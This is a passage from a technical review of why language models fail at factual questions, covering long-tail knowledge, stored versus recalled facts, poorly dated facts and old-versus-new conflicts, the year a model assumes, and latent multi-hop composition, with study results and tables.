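Models tend to lose facts that are rare in their training data, a pattern that a limit on total storage does not explain. In an early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each trivia question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the team estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer the rarest questions well. Retrieval made accuracy depend less on the number of relevant training documents.

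Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a mechanism. They start with a simplified network that learns many tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features. They prove that the best such network ranks every feature by its utility

u = π · λ

and keeps as many as it has room for, from the top down. Here π is how often the task appears in training, and λ is how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A rare task has a low π, so its features are the first to go. More training doesn't help, because the ranking stays the same.

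The training process makes this worse. In the simplified network, a small model learned something each time it met a rare task, but updates from common tasks overwrote it before the rare task appeared again, so the model had to start almost from zero. A larger model had already learned the common tasks well, so they produced weak updates that left what it had learned about the rare task mostly intact.

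To check this in real language models, the team trained networks of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks at controlled rates, from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one example every ten batches. The tasks were comparing tokens by a hidden ordering and addition in which totals wrap around, as on a clock. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. Models also did worse when the same number of examples came in clumps up to 100 batches apart, as expected if they forget between encounters.

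These experiments used tasks with a rule to discover, and a fact about a provincial governor has no rule, so they don't show directly how models lose facts. But the same explanation seems likely to apply to facts, perhaps more strongly, since nothing else in the training text reinforces an isolated fact. It also fits the drop from 2 bits to 1 that Allen-Zhu and Li found with fewer exposures, and the damage that junk text did. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that failures on rare and temporal knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

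### How much size buys in practice

Li tested how factual recall grows with size in real models. Li's benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of an institution or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. After removing ambiguous questions, Li compared scores with size for 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

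Each tenfold increase in model size added about 16 percentage points, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. On the fitted line, a three-billion-parameter model answers roughly 32% of the questions and a 300-billion-parameter model roughly 64%. In the Fractal tests, giving Qwen3-4B a search tool raised its SimpleQA score by 64 points. At Li's rate, a closed-book model would need to be about ten thousand times larger to gain as much, though this comparison is rough because the question sets are different.

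Newer models did not store measurably more facts for their size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, researchers have estimated that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If facts followed the same trend, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. This difference favors small models with search, because the skills they rely on, such as writing a query and reading a passage, are of the kind that need fewer parameters over time, while storing facts does not.

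The fit probably somewhat overstates the link between size and accuracy, because the way Li built the test creates part of that link. Li assigned questions to tiers by testing six reference models of increasing size, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model answered and a larger one missed. Scores also depend on how willing a model is to answer. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mostly to more frequent refusals. A model can therefore hold more facts than its closed-book score indicates.

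### Stored but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts that a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on each in two ways. The first test checked whether a model had stored the fact, which they call encoding. They gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the next statement. The second test checked whether the model knew the fact, using four plain questions without the article, two of them reversed. If the article says that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, a reversed question would be "Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club?"

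Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26–34% of them, and even with reasoning they failed on 11–12%. Most of these models' errors were failures to recall facts they had encoded.

Rare facts were again harder, but mostly because the model failed to recall them, not because it hadn't stored them, as the storage argument suggests. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reversed questions were also harder than forward ones when the model had to produce the answer, but equally hard or easier when it could choose from a list.

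Smaller models store fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the one-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Larger models had fewer encoding failures, so recall failures made up a larger share of their errors.

For the 95–98% figure, a fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests when given the article's text. It counted as known only if the model answered all four plain questions correctly, and this stricter standard explains some of the gap between storage and recall. A hundred words of context can narrow the possible answers, so a model may sometimes have inferred a fact it had not stored. Wikipedia is also close to the best case for storage, because developers make sure to train on it.

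### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Writing out steps can help a model recall a single fact as well as work through a chain of facts, though the reason is less obvious for a single fact. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but could not recall directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most with rare facts, improving Gemini 3 Pro's results by 20 points on them and by 11 on popular ones.

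Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team at Google Research, looked for the cause in *Thinking to Recall*. They asked mostly single-fact questions of models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. The detailed experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and point to two effects.

One way reasoning helps a model recall facts is by giving it extra computation. Researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, close to the 27.9% with normal reasoning. The network apparently uses the additional steps to keep working on the answer, regardless of the words. Filler did not match real reasoning when the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per question, and very long filler made results worse.

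Related facts also help the model reach the one it needs. The team took the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as a list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, the model without reasoning named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but it correctly named Birendra when given the earlier kings.

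Prompting itself in this way can also lead a model to a wrong answer. The team checked each intermediate fact by web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were right and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared answers to the same question. Retrieval has a similar effect, but the related facts come from a document instead of the model's memory, which may be wrong.

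### The storage argument at the frontier

Limited storage is a good explanation for why a small model with search can beat a model of a few billion parameters, which has never stored most of what an encyclopedia contains and can't recover the missing facts by reasoning. It explains a win over a frontier model only on facts more obscure than Wikipedia's. A frontier model has nearly all prominent, stable facts in its weights, and when it can reason before answering, it fails on only about one in nine of them. Retrieval can still help it with those failures, but a small model with search has much less room to win.

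It is unclear how obscure a fact must be before storage becomes the limit again. On Li's hardest tier, the best models answered only about 22–28% of questions, and Li believes some of those answers were lucky guesses. Reasoning made no difference there, which suggests that the facts are missing. One tier down, reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 16.5% to 46.4%, so many facts that seem to be missing at that level are stored. Across all 30 models that Li tested both ways, the average gain was only 2.3 points, partly because some models refused more often when reasoning.

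The evidence for near-complete storage also leaves out the facts that matter most for temporal questions, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that do not change over time. Their results show that a frontier model has probably stored where Oasis first played, but not whether it has stored who held an office in a given year, when the correct name depends on the year.

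## Why remembered facts are poorly dated

A model may have stored the name of every mayor a city has had and still give the wrong one for 2017. It has to pick the name that was correct that year, which is hard to learn because most training text doesn't show when its claims were true.

### How training blurs dates

Training text comes from many years, and training software normally shuffles it without regard to date. Most sentences were true when written, but few include a year. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that only about 3.9% of sentences in a large news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. A model can therefore be trained on both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" with no sign that they describe different years.

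A model learning to predict the next word does best by matching how often each continuation appears. For a prompt x without a date, the best prediction is an average over the times t when someone might have written it:

P(y | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · P(y | x, t)

A language model trained on text from different times learns how likely each answer is on average across those times, weighted by how much of the relevant text comes from each. Suppose 600 sentences name a club's former coach as its coach and 200 later ones name the successor. The prediction that best fits this text gives the former coach a probability of 75% and the successor 25%. A model that always outputs the most likely name will name the former coach every time, and more training on the same text won't change that. Adding the year to the prompt lets the model use the probabilities for that year instead of the average, but only if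 it has learned which name goes with which period.

Documents contain indirect clues to their date, such as the people and events they mention, which a model can use while reading. A short question contains few of these clues, so the model's answer stays closer to the average.

Dhingra and colleagues tested a simple remedy. They continued training T5 models on a million news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018. One version was trained on the text alone, and another on the text with its year of publication in front, as in "year: 2014". The test, TempLAMA, has 50,310 statements with a blank, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", each tied to a year between 2010 and 2020. Answers are scored out of 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer.

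| Model size | Trained without years | Trained with years |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| 770 million | 26.6 | 28.2 |
| 11 billion | 28.4 | 30.5 |

The model trained without years often gave the most prominent name from the whole period. It named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, when Jerome Powell held the post, and Theresa May as head of the UK government in 2011, when David Cameron was prime minister. The first answer is out of date and the second is five years early, so training on text from mixed dates can cause errors in either direction. Compared with models trained on a single year's articles, this model did worse on facts that held for less than five years and better on facts that held for longer.

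Adding years raised the scores only slightly, and they remained low, so most of the errors probably came from facts the models had never learned. The gain grew with model size, which makes sense because a date can only help a model choose among facts it has stored. The publication year is also only a rough guide, because an article may describe events from another year.

In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) found a related pattern in larger, since-replaced models, including OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-003. On TempLAMA, accuracy was highest for facts from the mid-2010s and fell for those from 2017 to 2020, although the models' training data extended beyond that period. One likely reason is that less text had accumulated about the newest facts.

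### Four ways to get a dated question wrong

Four different failures can produce a wrong answer to a dated question.

- The fact changed after the knowledge cutoff. Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Josh Shapiro had taken office in 2023.
- The model knows the fact but not its dates. It may have stored that both Cameron and May were prime minister and be unable to say which of them held office in 2011.
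- The weights contain both the older and the newer answer, and the older one wins. This is a conflict between stored facts.
- The model is wrong about what year it is now. If it treats 2023 as the present, it will answer a question about "last year" with facts from 2022.

One wrong answer can involve more than one of these. The Pennsylvania example comes from *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), which compared models' answers with dated lists of office-holders from Wikidata. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same Llama 2 model named Thomas Tuchel. The correct answer, Luis Enrique, took over after the model's cutoff, so its training data could not have included his appointment. But Tuchel had left before the cutoff, so the model also failed to give the latest answer its training data could have held.

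Models can give such outdated answers confidently, which makes them hard to catch. Elbadry and colleagues used 3,511 questions to test whether common uncertainty measures could identify facts that had changed since a model's cutoff. Across six models of up to nine billion parameters, the measures of confidence and correctness had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

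They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activations, and it scored 0.80 to 0.93. The models can't have learned about events after their cutoff, so the probe may partly be detecting how often the holder of a post changes. A formula based only on that rate scored 0.71 on questions where the probe scored 0.905, so the activations seem to carry further information. The probe could help a system decide when to search. If the system could check only the riskiest 20% of questions, the probe would find 63% of the outdated answers, against 45% for a standard measure of uncertainty.

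### When the older answer wins

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate conflict from missing knowledge. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Software kept a change only if the old holder had served at least 180 days and the new one started within 60 days of the old one's end date. The team has not finished checking a sample by hand, so some Wikidata errors may remain.

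They tested four base models, meaning models without further training to follow instructions. For each change, they measured how likely the model was to give each of the two names, first after an undated question ("Who is the head coach of Inter Milan?") and then after a dated one ("As of 2020, who was the head coach of Inter Milan?"). The date always fell within the newer holder's term. A conflict meets two conditions:

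P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) > P(old | q, c)

Here q is the question and c is the date. Each score is an average over the tokens in a name, so that long names are not at a disadvantage.

A model that knows nothing about either person could meet both conditions by chance. The team therefore kept a change only if the model, when asked the dated question, gave the newer name an average probability of at least about 5% per token. The table gives percentages.

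| Model | Older name preferred without a date (all changes) | Changes that passed the filter | Conflicts among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 28.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.4 | 39.8 | 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0 | 64.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 66.1 | 10.3 |

All four models preferred the older name only slightly more than half the time. Conflict explains few of those preferences, accounting for 596 of about 4,700 for Llama and 101 of about 4,600 for the smallest model. In the rest, the model either gave the newer name too little probability to pass the filter or preferred the older name even with the date. Conflict was more common in the larger models, but they also differ in training data and cutoff, so size may not be the cause. Every question in the test concerns a post that changed hands, so these rates don't show how common conflict is in ordinary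 use.

In the conflict cases, the team could make the models prefer the newer name by changing their internal activations. They ran the dated and undated questions separately, then copied the activations at one layer from the dated run into the undated one. At the best layer for each model, this switched the preference to the newer name in 72–85% of the cases tested. Adding one fixed vector to the activations switched 29–62% of cases, while a random vector of the same size switched 18–31%. The switches caused by random vectors suggest that many of these preferences were close to ties.

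Conflict is hard to detect without knowing the answer. Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' activations, but its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, far below that of the probe Elbadry and colleagues trained to detect changes after the cutoff. The classifier had few training examples, between 123 and 399 conflicts per model. Conflicts also seem to be specific to each model. Of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. A developer therefore can't draw up one list of facts that need a date.

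### What year the model takes it to be

The answer to a question about "now" depends on the current date, which a model's weights can't track. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the year a model treats as current in two ways. The stated year is the model's answer when asked directly. To find the implied year, they gave the model sentence openings such as "In 2021 there" and looked for the first year after which a present or future verb ("is", "will") was likelier to come next than a past-tense one ("was").

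Without other information, both the implied year and the stated year stay close to the end of the training data, but the stated year was unreliable until developers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. Across 13 base models, the implied year was about ten months from the training cutoff on average. Before fine-tuning, the two sizes of OLMo 2 studied gave average stated years between 2011 and 2016, although their training data ran to 2023. Afterwards, both gave 2023 every time.

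Developers often put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The team tested this practice by telling models that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. The smaller OLMo 2, fine-tuned with such prompts, stated the year it was given 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched only 1.7% of the time. Among newer models, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 always stated the year it was given, and its implied year matched 53% of the time, the highest rate in the study.

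These tests are harsher than normal use, because most of the target years are decades away from the training data, while a deployed model usually needs to move forward only a year or two. The study did not test whether the implied year affects which office-holder a model names, but it shows that a model can repeat today's date correctly while its choice of verbs still reflects an earlier year. When the researchers tried to infer the current year from the facts a model gave rather than from its verbs, they got no clear result, as one would expect if the weights mix facts from many periods.

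### Start and end dates

Answering some questions requires knowing both when a fact became true and when it stopped being true. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dumitru, Venktesh V and colleagues, 2025) has 1,655 questions that ask for every team a player joined or every political post a person held, with the years of each. The average question has more than eight correct entries, taken from the infoboxes (summary tables) in Wikipedia articles.

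They scored the names and the dates separately. For the dates, they compared the set of years in the correct interval, E, with the set in the model's answer, G:

Jaccard = |E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G|

Joe Biden was vice president from 2009 to 2017. If a model answers 2008 to 2016, the two ranges share eight of the ten years they cover together, so the date score is 0.8. The date score covers only the entries that the model named correctly. The name score, F1, combines the share of the model's entries that were correct with the share of the correct entries that it found. Both scores appear below out of 100.

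| What the model received | Mistral 7B, names | Mistral 7B, dates | GPT-4o-mini, names | GPT-4o-mini, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 36.6 | 36.0 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Infoboxes from a search | 60.7 | 58.1 | 68.5 | 72.9 |
| The correct infobox | 88.2 | 82.0 | 93.4 | 94.9 |

Retrieved documents helped both models with names and dates. Mistral 7B with search also beat GPT-4o-mini without it on names, 60.7 to 52.5. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, so it may not be much larger than Mistral 7B. On dates the two scored about the same, because step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o-mini's score without documents to 57.8. The test also favors search, because the system retrieved the same kind of table the researchers had used to build the questions.

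Without documents, the models made intervals too long or too short, and some errors also changed the order of events. One question asked which posts the Canadian politician Rob Nicholson held after he was defence minister. The model correctly listed foreign affairs but also listed justice, a post he had held before defence. It dated his time as justice minister from 2013 to 2015, which put the posts in the wrong order.

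### Can a date in the prompt replace search?

One objection to using search for dated questions is that a large closed-book model may need only a better prompt, if the newer fact is already in its weights and a date brings it out. In the conflict cases that Hossain and colleagues found, putting a year in front of the question ("In 2020: ...") made the newer name more likely than the older one 61–81% of the time, depending on the model.

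This result overstates how much dates help, because the team had selected cases in which the "As of" question had already produced a switch to the newer name. Even among these, a slightly different wording failed to produce the switch in 19–39% of cases. Across all 8,746 changes, the "As of" question raised the share of cases in which Llama preferred the newer name only from 46.0% to 50.5%. About 7% switched to the newer name, but nearly 3% switched from the newer name to the older one. For the smallest model, the share rose only from 47.0% to 47.5%.

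Comparing two supplied names is also easier than writing an answer. When the models wrote their own answers on a held-out set of conflict cases, the year prefix led them to give the newer name only 1–15% of the time. Many of the other answers, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President," named nobody. Models trained to follow instructions would probably answer such questions more directly, so the low rate probably reflects the use of base models as much as any difficulty with dates.

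In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how a date in a prompt helps a model recall the right fact. They gave four models of about eight billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and blocked parts of the network from accessing the year. The year affected the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, it changed how the model represented Ronaldo. From the middle layers on, information about the year also passed directly to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

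To test what the changed representation did, the researchers copied it from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This raised the model's score for Ronaldo's team in the first year and lowered its score for his team in the second, while leaving the scores for his other teams nearly unchanged. The year therefore helps the model select among answers it has already stored. The experiment included only facts that the models could already answer correctly for at least two different years, so it can't measure how often this selection works.

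A date in the prompt therefore helps only if the weights hold the right fact and connect it to roughly the right period. In the tests by Dhingra and colleagues, no model predicted the facts that changed after training, with or without years. In such cases, a date can at most signal to the model that its answer may be out of date.

The date must also be right. Hossain and colleagues took their dates from Wikidata, so each date fell within the newer holder's term. When they instead asked the models for "the current, most up-to-date fact", without a date, the newer name ranked ahead of the older one in only 15–42% of conflict cases. Today's date is easy to add to a question about the present, but in the Eiffel Tower question the model must first recall the date.

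None of these studies tests a current frontier model, which may link facts to dates better than the mostly small models they tested. That matters most for older, well-documented facts, where a large model may do as well as a small one with search if the prompt gives the date. For a fact that changed after the large model's cutoff, only the small model can find the new answer, provided its search returns a page from the right time.

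## Why stored facts are hard to combine

A model may recall when the Eiffel Tower opened and who was president of France throughout 1889, yet give the wrong answer when asked who was president when the tower opened. To answer without writing out the opening date, it has to retrieve the date internally and then use it to retrieve the president. This is called latent composition, and models do it much less reliably than they recall single facts. In the best controlled test, they did it worst when the intermediate fact was a year, so the problem affects temporal questions as well as chains of facts.

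### Two lookups in one pass

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers. To produce each token, the model passes the text through the stack once, from bottom to top. Each layer reads the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network keeps for every token, and adds to it. Earlier research suggests that each fact is stored mostly in a few neighboring layers.

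Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" to explain what follows from this. A direct answer would take four steps:

1. The lower layers work out that "the performer of Imagine" describes a person.
2. A layer that holds the fact about the song adds John Lennon, the bridge entity, to the hidden state.
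3. A higher layer that holds the fact about Lennon's marriage uses the bridge entity to find Yoko Ono.
4. The top layers turn that result into the next word.

The order matters because the text goes through the layers only once. If the fact about the song is in layer 20 and the fact about the marriage is in layer 10, the network identifies Lennon only after the text has passed the layer that stores his marriage. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. A model limited only by layer order should therefore answer about half of the two-hop questions for which it stores both facts, and more if it stores some facts in several layers.

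### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues, who also built Bamboogle, measured how often models fail to combine facts they know. They called this rate the compositionality gap:

gap = P(two-hop answer wrong | both single-hop answers right)

The compositionality gap is the share of multi-hop questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly. This condition separates failures to combine facts from failures to recall them. In OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the gap was about 40% and did not shrink as the models grew, because single-fact recall improved faster than composition.

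The gap can also widen as chains get longer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions of two to four hops by whether a model answered the whole question and each of its parts correctly. Their counts imply these gaps, in percent:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 59 | 59 |

These figures may understate the problem, because a model can sometimes answer a two-hop question correctly without combining any facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may say "United States" only because that name often appears near hers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) found that for 85% of the questions Press and colleagues had used, the person and the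 answer appeared together in at least one document in a large public training corpus.

### Storing a fact twice

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, approached composition through storage. They considered N people, each linked to others by R relationships such as "boss" or "mother", and questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Naming one person out of N takes log₂N bits. There are three ways a network could hold the answers:

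- **A memorized table** stores the answer to every two-hop question separately. Each person has R² such questions, so the table takes N·R²·log₂N bits.
- **A reusable lookup** stores each single fact once and runs the same lookup twice. It takes N·R·log₂N bits.
- **A lookup stored twice** keeps one copy of the facts in the lower layers and another in the higher layers. It takes 2·N·R·log₂N bits.

With 1,000 people and 17 relationships, storing every two-hop answer takes about 2.9 million bits, storing the facts once in a reusable lookup takes about 170,000, and storing them twice takes about 340,000. The reusable lookup needs the least space, but a standard transformer can't return to an earlier layer within a pass, so the best it can do is store the facts twice.

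To find out which method real networks use, the team trained transformers of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about invented people. They estimated how much information each model held under each method and compared it with the capacity of about 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li had measured. The estimates best fitted two copies of the facts in models that answered directly, but suggested a single copy in models that named the intermediate person before answering.

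The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. The team trained the models on some facts only as single questions, never as part of two-hop questions. Models that answered directly could not then use those facts in a chain. They could answer a new two-hop question only if other two-hop questions in training had used its first fact as a first step and its second fact as a second step.

The capacity evidence is rough because the models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, not the 2 bits used as a yardstick. A search of the hidden states for the intermediate person also found no clear difference between models that could compose facts and models that had only memorized them.

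Some of the smallest models did worse than their size required. With 4 relationships instead of 17, these models memorized the two-hop answers one by one and barely learned the single facts. They had room to learn the single facts and combine them, but switching to that method would have meant giving up answers they had already memorized.

If large models also need two copies of a fact to use it in a chain, rare facts are the hardest to combine, because a model that barely stores a fact once is unlikely to store it twice.

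### A lower bound for direct answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, proved how large a network must be to answer chains of k hops directly. In their setting there are N entities and R relations, and each relation links every entity to exactly one other. A model can hold these facts in two places. One is the embedding table, which gives each entity its own list of numbers. The other is the weights of the layers that process those lists. Let D be the number of bits in one entity's embedding and W the number of bits in the layers' weights. A network that answers every k-hop question correctly, without writing any steps, must satisfy

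W ≥ max(G, L) − R·D

G = (R − 1)·N·log₂(N/e) − N·D

L = p·[R^k·(log₂N − 1) − D], where p is N / (2R^(2k)) rounded down

G is roughly the number of bits needed to store all the facts, minus the number the N embeddings can hold. L comes from the number of chains that start at each entity. With 17 relations, an entity has 289 chains of two hops and 83,521 chains of four. The proof picks p entities whose chains don't overlap and counts the bits the network needs to get all of those chains right.

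To recall single facts, each embedding only needs to hold its entity's own R facts, and the layers can stay small. This isn't enough for a chain. Bob's embedding stores who his mother is, but her boss is stored in her embedding, which the network can't fetch in the middle of a pass. The team describes two solutions. The network can have k layers, each wide enough to hold all N·R facts, which amounts to storing them k times. Or each embedding can hold the end of every chain that starts at its entity, which takes space proportional to R^k.

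The bound is weak at realistic sizes. With a million entities, 17 relations, two hops and embeddings just large enough for each entity's own facts, it requires only about 20,000 bits in the layers, a tiny amount for a language model. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect the true requirement in this range is higher. The theorem therefore explains why long chains require many bits in the layers, but not why a model with billions of parameters fails at two hops.

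Writing out the steps removes the bound. A one-layer transformer can then answer chains of any length, with embedding size growing only in proportion to R·log N + k. Each intermediate answer becomes a new input token, so the network can look up that entity's facts in its embedding and treat every hop as a single-fact question. In the paper's experiments with 2,048 entities, small models that wrote their steps were almost perfect on up to four hops and 16 relations. Models that answered directly got sharply worse as either number grew.

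### Countries and years

The best evidence from large models comes from Yang and colleagues, who built a set of 7,232 two-hop questions called SOCRATES. They kept a question only if its starting entity and its answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. They also dropped cases where a model could guess the answer from part of the question, or wrote the bridge entity before answering. They tested 41 models and measured how often each answered correctly when it knew both single facts. The table shows the two best models' scores, in percent, when answering directly.

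| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Year | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All questions | 8.4 | 7.6 |

A country question might ask for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. A year question might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. The overall scores are close to the year scores because 6,975 questions go through a year and only 166 through a country. The country scores therefore come from few questions, but they held up when the team also removed cases where Google found the starting entity and the answer on the same page.

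It is unclear why countries work so much better, but Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often presents facts about them together or already combined. They also found the bridge entity in the hidden states of Mistral 7B, a smaller model, more often when that entity was a country than when it was a year. So the model often seems to fail before the second lookup begins.

This result connects temporal and multi-hop questions. A question with an implicit date, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower, has a date as its bridge, which is close to the kind of bridge models handled worst. The Eiffel Tower question is harder in one way than those in SOCRATES, which ask for something tied to a single year, such as a prize. Finding the president also requires checking a date against terms of office.

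Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now old, and newer models combine facts better. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent (No-CoT) Reasoning on Natural Facts* that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions directly, against about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. In at least some of the questions, the intermediate fact was a number. One, for example, asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The questions differ from those in SOCRATES, so the results don't measure how much the problem with years has eased, but the 5–7% figure is probably out of date for the strongest models.

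### Knowing both facts is not enough

Balesni and colleagues tested whether layer order explains the failures. They taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the spouses of fictional people and each spouse's birthplace. The training also included worked two-hop examples about some of the people. The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they answered directly about the remaining people, they did no better than chance.

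The team then trained Llama 3 so that facts about marriages went into its lower layers and facts about birthplaces into higher ones. The accuracy of its direct answers stayed at chance, even though the facts were now in the right order. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse about a third of the way up the network didn't help either.

Models did better when one of the two facts was real. For example, Llama 3 learned that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala and was then asked who created that person's favorite language. To answer, it had to combine the new fact with one from its original training, who created Scala. Llama 3 recalled about 65% of the real facts when asked directly and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. No document could have linked a fictional person to the answer, so the model must have combined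 the two facts when it answered correctly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation for the failures. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts, plus two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been the second step of another question in training. It failed if it had seen that fact only on its own, however long the training lasted.

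The reason seems to be that single facts don't teach the upper layers what they must do in a chain. When the model learns that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, its lower layers already produce "Yoko Ono", so the upper layers learn only to pass this on as output. In a chain, they must start from Lennon and find his spouse. As evidence, the team found that a simple linear formula could almost reproduce what the upper layers did with single facts, but fitted what they did with two-hop questions much less well.

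They then changed the network to run the same four layers twice, so that both lookups could use one copy of the facts. On questions where the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when the first fact was familiar from other chains and to 84% when it was not. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the corresponding scores were 79% and 66%. This is good evidence that the missing ability is reusing the lookup, at least in small models. It may also explain the result with Scala, since ordinary text probably uses facts about well-known things in many combinations.

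### Does recall follow the order of the layers?

The account so far assumes that the network finds the bridge entity first and the answer later. Liu and colleagues found that this order often doesn't hold for longer chains. They took the hidden state from each layer of GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, inserted it into a separate prompt, and checked which entities the model generated. Two-hop questions followed the expected order. In four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the end of the question at about layer 4 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name, at about layer 6.

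One explanation is that a model's early layers recall a broad set of likely answers from the wording of the question, and later layers pick one. If so, step-by-step reasoning is only one of several ways the model can reach an answer. To test whether the early guess affects the result, researchers disrupted the early layers at the end of the question. This hurt GPT-J, the weaker model, much more than Llama 3.

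This weakens the layer-order account of how models get long chains right, but it does less to weaken the account of why they get them wrong. An answer that appears before its bridge entity may come from the kind of association Yang and colleagues tried to remove. Such associations help with famous facts that people often mention together, but not with a chain through an obscure building and a provincial office. The study also covers only two models, one of them from 2021.

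### Composition when the facts are in the prompt

Models can fail to combine facts even when they don't have to recall them. A later study in *Physics of Language Models*, the series in which Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage capacity, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each on one or two trillion tokens. One test gave each model the birth years of three people, then said which of them each of three other people shared a birth year with. For example, it might say that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and the model had to give Bob's birth year. With three years to choose from, a guess is right a third of the time.

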